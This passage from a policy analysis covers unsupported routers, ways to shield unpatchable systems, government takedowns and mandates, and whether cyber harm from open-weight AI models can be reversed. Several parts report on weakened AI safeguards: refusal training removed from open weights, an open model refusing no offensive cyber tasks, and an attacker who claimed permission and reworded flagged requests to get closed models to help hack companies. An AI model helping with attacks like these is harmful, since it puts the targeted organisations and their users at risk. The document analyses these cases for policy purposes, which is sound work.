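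*FBI L.A. Helps Yank Plug on SocksEscort Router Scam* (Hoodline, 2026) reports that SocksEscort had advertised 369,000 internet addresses over the years. A home router's address can change many times, so the number of separate devices may be lower. The botnet was also much smaller at any one time. In February 2026, about 8,000 infected routers were available to buy, some 2,500 of them in the United States. Even 8,000 is plenty for fraud, since a thief needs only a few addresses at a time.

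Governments also use other people's routers. In April 2026, the NSA (2026) backed an FBI warning that Russian military intelligence was exploiting vulnerable routers to steal sensitive information. American and foreign authorities had recently disrupted one network of compromised routers.

The owner of an infected router may never notice, because the internet still works and the people who lose money are strangers. An owner who heeds a warning buys a new router mainly for other people's benefit, which helps explain why old routers stay plugged in after years of warnings.

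Abandoned devices are only part of this problem, and perhaps not the largest part. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) reports on a study that found known flaws with available patches were by far the biggest risk to connected devices. The AVrecon totals aren't limited to unsupported routers either. If most infected devices already have a patch available, automatic updates would do more good than longer support.

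Figures on neglected routers often combine devices that no longer receive updates with devices whose owners haven't installed them. Forescout found that 63 percent of DrayTek routers and 90 percent of exposed Sierra Wireless routers had either reached the end of their life or lacked patches for five-year-old flaws, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Attackers can target both kinds, but an owner can make a router safe without replacing it only if an update is available.

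### How long unsupported devices stay in use

There is little direct evidence of how long people keep a router after support ends, because they don't report throwing one out. The FBI's 2025 warning still mentioned routers from 2010 or earlier, and the WRT610N, one of the Linksys models that criminals were using, went on sale in 2008. These cases show that some routers stay in use for 15 years or more, but not how many do.

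Suppose a maker sells a router for three years, ends support five years after its launch, and every buyer keeps it for eight years. A router bought on the first day goes without updates for its last three years, and one bought on the last day goes without them for its last six. If sales are steady, the average router is unsupported for 4.5 of its eight years, or 56 percent of its life. Two more years of updates would reduce that share to 31 percent.

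Suppose that somebody discovers a serious flaw in this router six years after the launch, a year after support ended. Every router the maker sold is still in use and vulnerable. The earliest buyers replace theirs eight years after the launch and the last buyers eleven years after, so half of the routers are gone 9.5 years after the launch. The flaw's half-life is therefore 3.5 years, compared with about two and a half weeks for known exploited flaws in the Qualys data.

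In the extended model of the patching race, p, the share of machines that never get patched, would be 100 percent for this router, so the number of vulnerable routers falls only as fast as people replace them. Many owners keep a router until it breaks rather than replacing it after eight years, so some flawed routers would still be running long after year 11.

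## Protecting systems that cannot be patched

An attacker has to reach a flaw to exploit it, so the owner of a device that no longer gets patches can still protect it by blocking the routes to the flaw or switching off the faulty code. The owner can also limit the damage that a break-in could do. When owners have done nothing, governments have sometimes cleaned infected devices themselves or ordered their replacement.

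### Shielding a hospital scanner

Suppose a hospital has a CT scanner that contains Unpack 2.3. The scanner's maker has ended support, so the flaw is permanent, and a new scanner would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The scanner gets the day's appointments from a scheduling server, fetches patients' earlier images from an archive as compressed files, and sends new images back. Any of the hospital's 5,000 computers can also connect to it. An attacker who takes over a receptionist's computer can therefore run commands on the scanner by sending it a doctored file.

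Lee recommends starting with an inventory, because nobody can protect a machine they don't know about. Old systems produce distinctive network traffic, which makes them fairly easy to find. But the traffic seldom shows which libraries a device contains, so the hospital may know that it has an old scanner without knowing that the scanner contains Unpack.

The next step is segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and restricting the traffic between them. Technicians list the machines that the scanner needs to communicate with. They give the scanner its own virtual network, which behaves as if it had separate cables, and set the network equipment to refuse connections from everything except the archive and the scheduling server. A worm that infects the receptionist's computer then cannot reach the scanner from there. Lee considers segmentation well suited to operational technology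 because such systems often connect to only a few others.

Segmentation also works against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, because it restricts who can connect regardless of what they send. It doesn't stop attacks that come through machines still allowed to connect. If a patient brings a disc of images from another clinic and staff load it into the archive, the archive could pass a malicious file to the scanner even though nobody has broken into the archive. Attackers can also take over a permitted machine, or use stolen credentials to log in through a VPN or jump host, whose connections segmentation rules normally allow.

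To guard against harmful files from permitted machines, the hospital can add virtual patching, which filters out known attack traffic. A firewall in front of the scanner inspects everything that arrives. For Unpack, the firewall could compare each file's declared length with its real length and discard the file if they differ. The volunteers' patch makes the same check, but the hospital can update the firewall without touching the scanner. A cruder filter that recognized only the researcher's original file would miss a harmful file with a different length.

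Virtual patching gives little protection against undiscovered flaws, because nobody can write a filter for a flaw they don't know about. The firewall also can't inspect encrypted files unless the hospital sets it up to decrypt them. Virtual patching is also of limited use for equipment that is insecure by design. A Modbus command to stop a pump looks the same whether an engineer or an attacker sends it, and a filter that blocked all such commands would stop the engineer too.

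A firewall can itself give attackers a way in. In a 2025 emergency directive, CISA told federal agencies to find all their Cisco ASA and Firepower devices, which are mostly firewalls, and check them for signs of a break-in. Attackers were exploiting flaws in the devices, including one that let them run commands. Agencies had to upgrade the devices they were keeping and disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported. A hospital that installs a firewall but doesn't keep it updated has added another unpatched machine to its network.

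Finally, the hospital could disconnect the scanner from all networks, which is called an air gap. No one could then attack it over a network. But staff would have to carry images on discs or USB drives, which can also bring in a tampered file. A specialist at another site could also no longer see a stroke patient's scan within minutes.

Air gaps tend to fail because of that inconvenience. Lee writes that staff and contractors frequently breach them to save time. Somebody sets up a temporary link to transfer data, or a wireless connection for a quick repair, and it stays in place. He adds that people also get around data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. A diode could let the scanner send images out while blocking everything coming in, but the scanner would then receive no appointments or earlier images, and someone would soon look for a way around the diode. Lee still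 thinks an air gap can be appropriate if the owner keeps checking for breaches.

Lee's case is plausible, but Cisco sells firewalls of the kind he recommends, and he gives no figures for how many attacks any of these measures stop. The National Audit Office offers some independent support. It found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched NHS organizations from WannaCry, though it made that judgment afterwards and about a single worm. The finding also suggests a practical problem, since the infected organizations had evidently neglected their firewalls as well as their patches. Compensating controls need regular attention, and owners who are short of staff may not keep up with either the controls or the patching.

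AI might reduce the work of protecting these systems. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends AI systems that constantly monitor networks and quickly repair weaknesses. It also recommends giving money and expertise to operators of old control systems, such as municipal waterworks. But it acknowledges that the strongest results for AI monitoring and repair still come from pilots and controlled tests.

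### Switching off the faulty code

Another approach is to leave the flaw in place but stop the program from running the code that contains it. Existing settings could do this for only 25.2 percent of the flaws Huang and colleagues examined, so they built Talos, a tool that adds such settings automatically. It is unrelated to Cisco's research group of the same name.

The tool relies on code that programs already have for handling errors. A program consists of many functions, each performing one task. When a function can't finish its task, it commonly returns an error code, and the rest of the program carries on without the result. The tool finds the right error code for each function and adds a switch at the start of the function. When the switch is on, the function returns the error code immediately, so the flawed code doesn't run.

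A developer therefore only needs to know which function contains the flaw, not its exact cause. In Unpack's case, the function that expands files would report that it couldn't open them. The doctored file would do nothing, but the scanner couldn't open genuine compressed images either.

Huang and colleagues tested the switches against 11 real flaws in five Linux programs, and the switches blocked the attack every time. In eight cases the program kept its main functions. For one flaw in the web server lighttpd, the switch disabled one login method, while the published advice was to disable them all. Another lighttpd flaw was in the function that checked the website name in each request, and switching that function off made the server refuse almost every visitor.

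To estimate how many flaws the method could cover, the researchers first found that the tool could protect 75.1 percent of functions. They then tested 320 of the switches, and 71.3 percent of those left the program's main features working. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated coverage of 53.5 percent (0.751 × 0.713), about twice that of existing settings.

This comparison is rough, because the 53.5 percent is a share of functions and the 25.2 percent is a share of real flaws. They would be comparable only if flaws were spread evenly across functions. On the other hand, Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office, which the tool was not tested on, raised the 25.2 percent figure for existing settings. In the four programs in both samples, settings could switch off only 17 of 119 flaws, or 14 percent.

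The method would help an abandoned device only if its maker had built in the switches before support ended, because the tool needs the program's source code. Huang and colleagues suggest building them into phones and embedded devices, where an owner could later turn on a switch by changing a settings file, but they did not test the method on such devices. They also accept that a switch may occasionally crash the program. A crash is usually better than a break-in for a web server, but it could be worse for a ventilator.

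### Keeping the physical process safe

Some equipment can be designed so that a break-in does limited physical harm. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues for this approach on behalf of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center. He wants operators to identify the functions that must not fail, trace exactly how the plant performs them, and redesign the plant so that no computer can cause the worst failures.

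For example, a mechanical relief valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller commands, and it has no software to attack. In the waterworks, an overflow pipe would carry off the excess water if an attacker kept the pump running after the tank was full. Neither protection becomes less effective when AI finds more flaws in the controller.

They don't keep the plant running, though. An attacker could still turn the pump off and leave a town without water, or lock a hospital's scanner and demand a ransom. Steffenson claims only that the consequences would stay within limits. He doesn't want operators to disconnect everything.

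He also argues that redesign is becoming more competitive as the costs of monitoring and responding to attacks rise. He offers no figures, and he manages the laboratory's research on the subject. The cost of redesign probably varies a great deal, since a new plant can include a relief valve from the start, while an old one may have to shut down to add it.

### Removing malware from privately owned routers

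All of these measures require the owner to know there is a problem, and few owners of hijacked home routers do. American authorities have sometimes cleaned such routers remotely with a court's permission.

One target was the KV Botnet, a network of routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide their attacks on critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News (2024), the FBI used the malware's own communication system to command it to delete itself from routers in the United States. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled the botnet. It notified the owners directly, or through their internet providers if it had no contact details.

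The operation removed the malware but left the flaws in place. The vast majority of the routers were end-of-life Cisco and NetGear models, according to a government statement quoted by SC Media, so most owners could not expect a patch. The US Justice Department warned that restarting a router without further precautions would leave it open to reinfection. People often restart a router when their internet connection is slow, so many could have undone the protection by accident. It is unclear how many of the cleaned routers were infected again.

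The same approach has worked on a larger scale. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes an FBI operation against a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, including cameras and video recorders as well as routers, and the hackers' failed attempt to stop it.

But attackers often come back. In January 2024 the Justice Department neutralized a network of hundreds of routers used by a Russian military intelligence unit, and later had to act against another router network that the same unit had compromised. In 2018 a court-authorized operation took the VPNFilter botnet from a different Russian group, Sandworm. According to the Justice Department, an apparent successor that used WatchGuard and ASUS devices had emerged by June 2019.

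A new botnet suggests that a takedown disrupts a determined group for a limited time, perhaps about a year in Sandworm's case. It doesn't prove that the cleaned devices were reinfected, because attackers can hijack different ones. The only lasting remedy for an unsupported router is to replace it.

### Orders to replace old equipment

On February 5, 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls and routers. Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) quotes CISA's warning that exploitation of these devices creates "a significant threat to federal property". Edge devices are attractive targets because attackers can reach them from the internet and use them to get into newer, supported systems behind them.

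The table gives the deadlines, calculated from the summary published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software where the maker offers a supported version |
| May 5, 2026 | Tell CISA which devices on its list of unsupported models they have |
| February 5, 2027 | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended, and extend the inventory to all unsupported edge devices |
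| August 5, 2027 | Remove all the other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| February 5, 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices and removing them before support ends |

Agencies may put off an update that would interfere with essential work. The first deadline for removing devices is two months away, so it is too early to measure how well the order works.

The directive leaves out most of the equipment that is hardest to patch. It exempts operational technology, so an agency can keep an unsupported controller that runs a building's ventilation. It also exempts military and intelligence systems, and cloud services that agencies buy through the government's approved marketplace. Private companies, hospitals and households do not have to follow it, although CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), issued with the FBI and Britain's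 National Cyber Security Centre, strongly encourages other organizations to do so. Those organizations have to work out for themselves which devices are affected, because CISA has not published its list.

Agencies also have to pay for the replacements, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects those with a lot of old technology to need whole new systems. A federal agency can find the money more easily than a small clinic. Extending the order to everyone would therefore require funding as well as legal authority.

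### Minimum support periods in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to reduce the number of abandoned devices by requiring manufacturers to support their products for longer. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

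From then on, a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a non-binding guide by Commission staff, explains that five years isn't enough for products that usually last longer, such as routers and industrial control systems. But manufacturers can also weigh other factors, such as how long competitors support similar products, so support doesn't have to last as long as the device.

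The five years apply to each unit a manufacturer puts on the market, which makes the rule stricter than it sounds. In the earlier example, a maker sells a router for three years and stops supporting it five years after launch, while buyers keep each unit for eight years. Under the Act, the last units enter the market in year three and need support until year eight. If the maker sends the same updates to every unit, a router bought on the first day has support for its whole life, and one bought on the last day lacks it for the final three years. The average unsupported time falls from 4.5 years to 1.5, or from 56 to 19 percent of the router's life. The maker would also have to deal with the serious flaw discovered in year six.

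A buyer can still lose some of that protection if a shop takes years to sell its stock. In the guide's example, a manufacturer puts 10,000 devices on the market in January 2028 with five years of support. A distributor can legally keep selling leftover units after support ends in January 2033.

During the support period, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities according to their risk, which doesn't always mean writing a patch. In another of the guide's examples, a router contains a library with a flaw much like Unpack's, but its firmware never uses the faulty functions. The manufacturer can document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular update. If the flaw is dangerous and the library's developers won't help, the manufacturer has to write a patch itself, replace the library or disable the affected functions. In exceptional cases, it may have to recall the product.

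The Act also addresses slow installation. Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out. This doesn't apply to industrial equipment where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The manufacturer isn't responsible if an owner fails to install an update.

The Act wouldn't cover the hospital's scanner, because medical devices fall under separate EU rules. Cars and certified aircraft equipment are exempt too. The biggest gap is equipment already in use. Products that reached the market before December 11, 2027, are exempt from the support requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later, and an ordinary security fix wouldn't normally count. A router sold earlier in 2027 could stay in use until 2037 without any support obligation under the Act.

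Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, even in older products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. They also have to inform affected users, and the authorities can do so if a manufacturer doesn't. However, the manufacturer doesn't have to fix the flaw in a product sold before the main duties apply, so the owner of an old router may learn that criminals are attacking it but have no update to install.

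## Are the cyber harms of open models reversible?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release, because other people keep copies on their own computers. Whether the harm can be reversed therefore depends mostly on what defenders can do for the systems under attack. The owner of an unsupported router, for example, can unplug it and buy another.

### Recalling the model, closing the flaws and undoing the damage

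People who call the cyber harms of open models reversible may mean that a developer can recall the model, that defenders can fix the flaws it finds, or that victims can undo the damage. These claims need different evidence, and the first is false.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop offering the download and ask hosting sites to do the same, but can't revoke copies that people already have. Users can also pass those copies to each other directly. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that monitoring, access controls and limits on use stop working once people run a model on their own machines. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Often there are few refusals to remove. The Next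 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

Nobody can recall an open model, but that would matter less if defenders patched every flaw it found. Suppose a criminal uses an open model to find the flaw in Unpack. Once every affected machine runs the repaired version, that discovery is worthless, but the criminal still has the model and can use it to search another library. Patching reverses the effect of the whole release only if the model eventually has no flaws left to find.

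Undoing damage is different again, because a patch doesn't bring back stolen records or reschedule a canceled operation.

### What a release adds to the existing risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and closed models already make possible. Suppose criminals with older tools break into 1,000 companies a year, closed AI models raise the number to 1,200, and an open release then raises it to 1,250. The release adds 50 break-ins a year if the closed models would have been available anyway. Critics who count all 250 additional break-ins are measuring the effect of capable AI in general.

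Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst first describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, judges how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete, including the analysis of cyber risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.

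Patching is relevant to the step about ease of defense, which covers how defenses will change once the new risk appears. Open models may contribute to those defenses. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated vulnerability searches. Attackers had long had free search tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way. Language models were also already improving defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

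That judgment depended on the paper's stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding vulnerabilities and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

The assumption about access has proved right for some defenders, since Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations before criminals could get anything similar. Investment is much less even. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The assumption about better models is also less certain now, because models have quickly improved at finding flaws and writing exploits. The 2024 estimate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a model released today, although its method is still useful.

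### The argument in five premises

The case for calling the harms reversible rests on five premises:

1. People can fix the flaws that a model finds.
2. Fixes appear before attackers gain the capability, or soon afterwards.
3. Fixes reach the systems that matter.
4. Owners can shield the systems that fixes don't reach.
5. Victims can repair the damage that happens anyway.

A single machine doesn't need all five. A browser is safe if somebody writes a fix in time and the browser installs it. An unsupported hospital scanner can't get a fix, but the hospital may be able to shield it. If patching and shielding both fail, the harm is still temporary as long as the victim can recover fully.

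People can fix most programming mistakes, but they can't fix the flaws in equipment such as Modbus controllers that execute commands from anyone, or in code that a manufacturer has built permanently into a chip. People already knew without AI that Modbus has no passwords, but an open model could still increase the danger by explaining the equipment to an attacker who doesn't know how an industrial plant works.

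### How much warning defenders get

Lead time is the interval between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones. During this interval, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can run a comparable model without restrictions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks ranged from ones for people with a technical background but little security experience to ones for experts with ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

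The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model had to attack without help. One range required 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thought it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For each open model, AISI found the closed model that had performed about as well, then compared their release dates.

The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162.

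In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defenses and concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. The last lead time in the table is calculated from the release dates.

| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
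| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

AISI measured a lead time of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the warning time has since shortened. AISI's and Epoch's figures may differ less than they seem to, because AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch appears to count up to October, when GLM-5.3 was already out.

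None of these estimates is precise. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might do better. But the ranges in its July study had no staff or software responding to attacks. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

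Mythos gives some idea of how much defenders can patch before open models catch up. Anthropic provided it to selected organizations in April. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches a later Mythos model, is the first open model to equal that early version, defenders had about seven months. By early November, Mozilla had long since fixed all of its Mythos findings, but open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of theirs. Even allowing for reports that were recent or mistaken, seven months was clearly not enough for the maintainers to patch everything.

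Lead time also overstates how much warning defenders get about flaws that already have a public fix, because an attacker who can read the fix doesn't need a model good enough to find the flaw. In Epoch's Firefox test, described earlier, GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each (Jaeho Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). When defenders find a flaw with a closed model and publish the fix, that fix can therefore let attackers exploit the flaw with a weaker open model.

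### Where the warning helps

The extended model of the patching race estimates how many machines could still be exposed when the lead time runs out. If a fix comes out on the first day, owners install it at the 2022 rate, and 9 percent of machines never get it, the model predicts that about a third of all machines will still be unpatched after 180 days. The next table compares this result with those for other kinds of system and other lead times. The second row uses the faster rate fitted to Qualys's 2025 data and still assumes that 9 percent of machines never get the fix. The factories shut down once a year and need two months to test an update, as in the earlier example. The last row does not account for owners replacing their routers.

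| Systems | Unpatched after 90 days | After 180 days | After 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines patched at the 2022 rate | 58% | 35% | 16% |
| Machines patched at the 2025 rate | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Factories with a yearly shutdown | 92% | 67% | 17% |
| Discontinued routers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the 2025 rate, nearly all the machines that will ever get the patch have it within three months, so a longer warning makes little difference. (The formula is slightly optimistic here, as the earlier check against Qualys's data showed.) Factories benefit most from a long warning, because half of them reach a shutdown between day 180 and day 360, when they can install the fix. A longer warning does not help discontinued routers.

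These figures assume that the fix is ready as soon as the closed model is. If defenders take 90 days to find a flaw, report it and write the fix, only 90 days of a 180-day lead remain for installation. At the 2022 rate, 58 percent of the machines would still be unpatched when attackers got the capability.

Owners of equipment that can't be patched could use the warning to replace it, but replacement is slow. CISA gave federal agencies 18 months, about three times the current lead time, to remove all the unsupported edge devices they had identified.

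Shielding a device is quicker than replacing it, since a technician can restrict a scanner's connections in much less time than a hospital needs to buy a new scanner. But shielding requires an attentive owner. A hospital with good technicians can be one, though most households with old routers and many small companies won't be.

### Damage that outlasts the flaw

The 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows why patching a system may not undo the harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recounts how Apache announced a serious flaw in Struts, the web software it maintains, on March 6. Equifax's staff received the warning and patched their systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers began exploiting that application on May 13, and the company didn't notice and shut it down until late July.

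By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax could remove the vulnerable application, rebuild its security department and pay at least $380 million in compensation, but it could not get the records back. They included dates of birth, which customers cannot change as they would a stolen password.

Other damage is easier to reverse. A company with good backups can restore files that ransomware has locked, though it still loses the days it couldn't work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* puts worldwide losses from WannaCry at more than $4 billion, but most victims went back to normal operation. But intruders who leave a hidden way back in, as they did on the firewalls hacked last October, can keep causing harm until somebody finds it. And if an attacker changes the dose on an insulin pump, replacing the pump doesn't reverse any injury the wrong dose has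 already caused.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that many interrupted businesses can repair the damage, but victims cannot repair the damage from stolen secrets or serious injuries. Even the quickest attacks can do permanent harm. For example, an attacker may be able to copy a database in less time than it takes to test the patch that would have protected it.

### Whether the flaws run out

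If software contains a limited number of flaws, AI could eventually find them all, and open models that search for them would become less dangerous. But if the number is practically unlimited, each better model will find more, and defenders will never finish patching.

Lohn and Jackson describe the search for flaws in a piece of software with the formula

R(t) = C × t^(−α)

where R is the number of new flaws found per week, C is the initial rate and t is the time in weeks. The exponent α measures how quickly the search dries up. If α is above 1, the total number of discoveries approaches a limit. If it is below 1, discoveries become rarer but the total keeps growing.

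In their examples, a simple fuzzer, which feeds a program random variations of its normal input and waits for a crash, had an exponent between 2 and 4. Participants in a bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws, had an exponent of about 0.4. Lohn and Jackson also imagine an AI that starts at the same rate as the bounty participants but is better at finding difficult flaws, with an exponent ten times smaller. The totals below are sums of their formula from the first week onward. The fuzzer's row uses an exponent of 3, which fits their starting rate.

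| Search | Exponent | Flaws found in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People in a bug bounty program | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| Imagined AI | 0.04 | 271 | 2,524 |

A fuzzer soon finds every flaw it can recognize in a program, but the program may still be unsafe, because people keep finding other kinds of flaws. Likewise, the next model may find many flaws in a program where the previous one found none.

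Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster searches are better for developers who want to clear out flaws before releasing a product, since they leave fewer for attackers. They worry that more creative searches could keep "flooding the market with vulnerabilities". As they acknowledge, no program has infinitely many flaws, so the lower two rows must level off eventually, but the formula doesn't show when.

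Recent results don't yet show a limit to how many vulnerabilities AI models can find. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes research on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which many companies and volunteers already scrutinize. Mythos had reportedly found 479 vulnerabilities in it. A team at Arizona State University found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after giving the models a better procedure, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. By then, the team couldn't write up vulnerabilities as fast as it found them.

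We can't tell from these totals how many flaws are left. The kernel might have few left if the team's 1,000 included nearly all of the 479 that Mythos found, but it would have many more if the two sets hardly overlapped. Forescout's AI search of network code missed many flaws that researchers already knew about, which makes it more likely that many remain.

There is nevertheless a good argument that defenders will eventually benefit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarizes earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. At low levels of effort, extra searching helps attackers, because defenders are unlikely to have found the same flaw. At high levels, it helps defenders, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and defenders can hope to find them all. Tony Anscombe, writing for WeLiveSecurity,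 adds that developers can scan new software before releasing it. He hopes that the discovery of flaws will peak and then decline, but says this may be "misplaced optimism".

The argument is strongest for software with an active maintainer and automatic updates. It is weaker for programs that change every week, because new code and even repairs can introduce flaws. For abandoned devices, a thorough search for flaws could increase the risk of attack. Suppose the maintainers of Unpack find and fix every flaw in the library over the next five years. New products become safer, but the discontinued router still runs the old version, and attackers can learn about every flaw in it from the public record of the repairs.

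### The case for keeping capable models closed

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for treating the most capable AI somewhat like nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, developers to protect model weights from theft, and AI companies to detect and refuse malicious requests. Publishing a dangerous model's weights undermines the last two measures. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially concerned about terrorists attacking critical infrastructure, where patching is slow.

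Their case is stronger because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later if it proves harmless, whereas nobody can take back a dangerous model after release. Waiting deprives defenders of a tool they could have used, but only until the model is released.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI makes unpatched software more dangerous for companies with old systems and few security staff, which it calls "trailing-edge organizations". Many of these companies have avoided serious attacks because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets, so they saw no reason to spend more on security. AI puts them at greater risk by doing much of the criminal's work and letting less skilled people attempt an attack. It may also remove habits and clues that investigators use to identify attackers.

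Cheaper attacks could make small targets worth attacking. Suppose a criminal has a 2 percent chance of getting a $5,000 ransom from a small clinic. The expected return is $100, too little to justify a week's work. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real attacks have other costs, and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two. But at prices like these, an automated attempt on the clinic could be worthwhile, and an open model would let the criminal make thousands of attempts without a provider noticing.

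This is the best argument that open models could do lasting harm, because it explains how an old flaw that attackers have ignored for years could suddenly become dangerous. It is still largely a prediction. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew far more slowly than the number of published flaws. But counts of flaws could miss the change, because they don't rise when an attacker uses the same flaw against ten times as many clinics.

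### The case for open models

Attackers already have closed models and older tools that expose many of the same systems as open models do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He gave the models vague instructions and claimed to have permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded those requests and continued.

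The case supports Uren's view that a model often can't tell a criminal from a legitimate security tester. Even so, when the provider of a closed model learns of such an attack, it can ban the user, improve its filters and look for similar customers, none of which the provider of an open model can do. In this case, though, the filters did little good while the attacks were under way.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers still find plenty of victims through years-old flaws, so they have little reason to ask an AI for new ones. If so, slow patching reduces the marginal risk of an open model, since attackers can already break in without it. But the old flaws become more useful to them if AI reduces the labor needed to attack each victim. How much risk an open model adds therefore depends on whether attackers are short of flaws or short of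 labor. Sanabria's evidence suggests that they are not short of flaws, so the argument about trailing-edge organizations still stands.

Openness can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that an organization can run an open model on its own computers and train it on its own security data, which a hospital or weapons manufacturer may be unwilling to send to an outside company. If only a few large firms have access to the best models, everyone else must defend themselves with worse tools. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it.

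Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits from their popularity. Its argument is still strong for a company that maintains its own code and can act on what the model finds, but it is weaker for abandoned equipment. Hugging Face says that most old firmware is closed and no longer maintained, and that AI makes such firmware easier to analyze. That mostly helps attackers if the owner has no patch to install.

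Before the PHP emergency in October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if somebody had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger. As evidence, he noted that GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos, had been available for over a month with little public sign of change.

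Lambert (2026) returned to the prediction on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious flaws and attacks. He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous, and he thought "fine" might understate a difficult and expensive period of repair. He also noted that Epoch's Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, because a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

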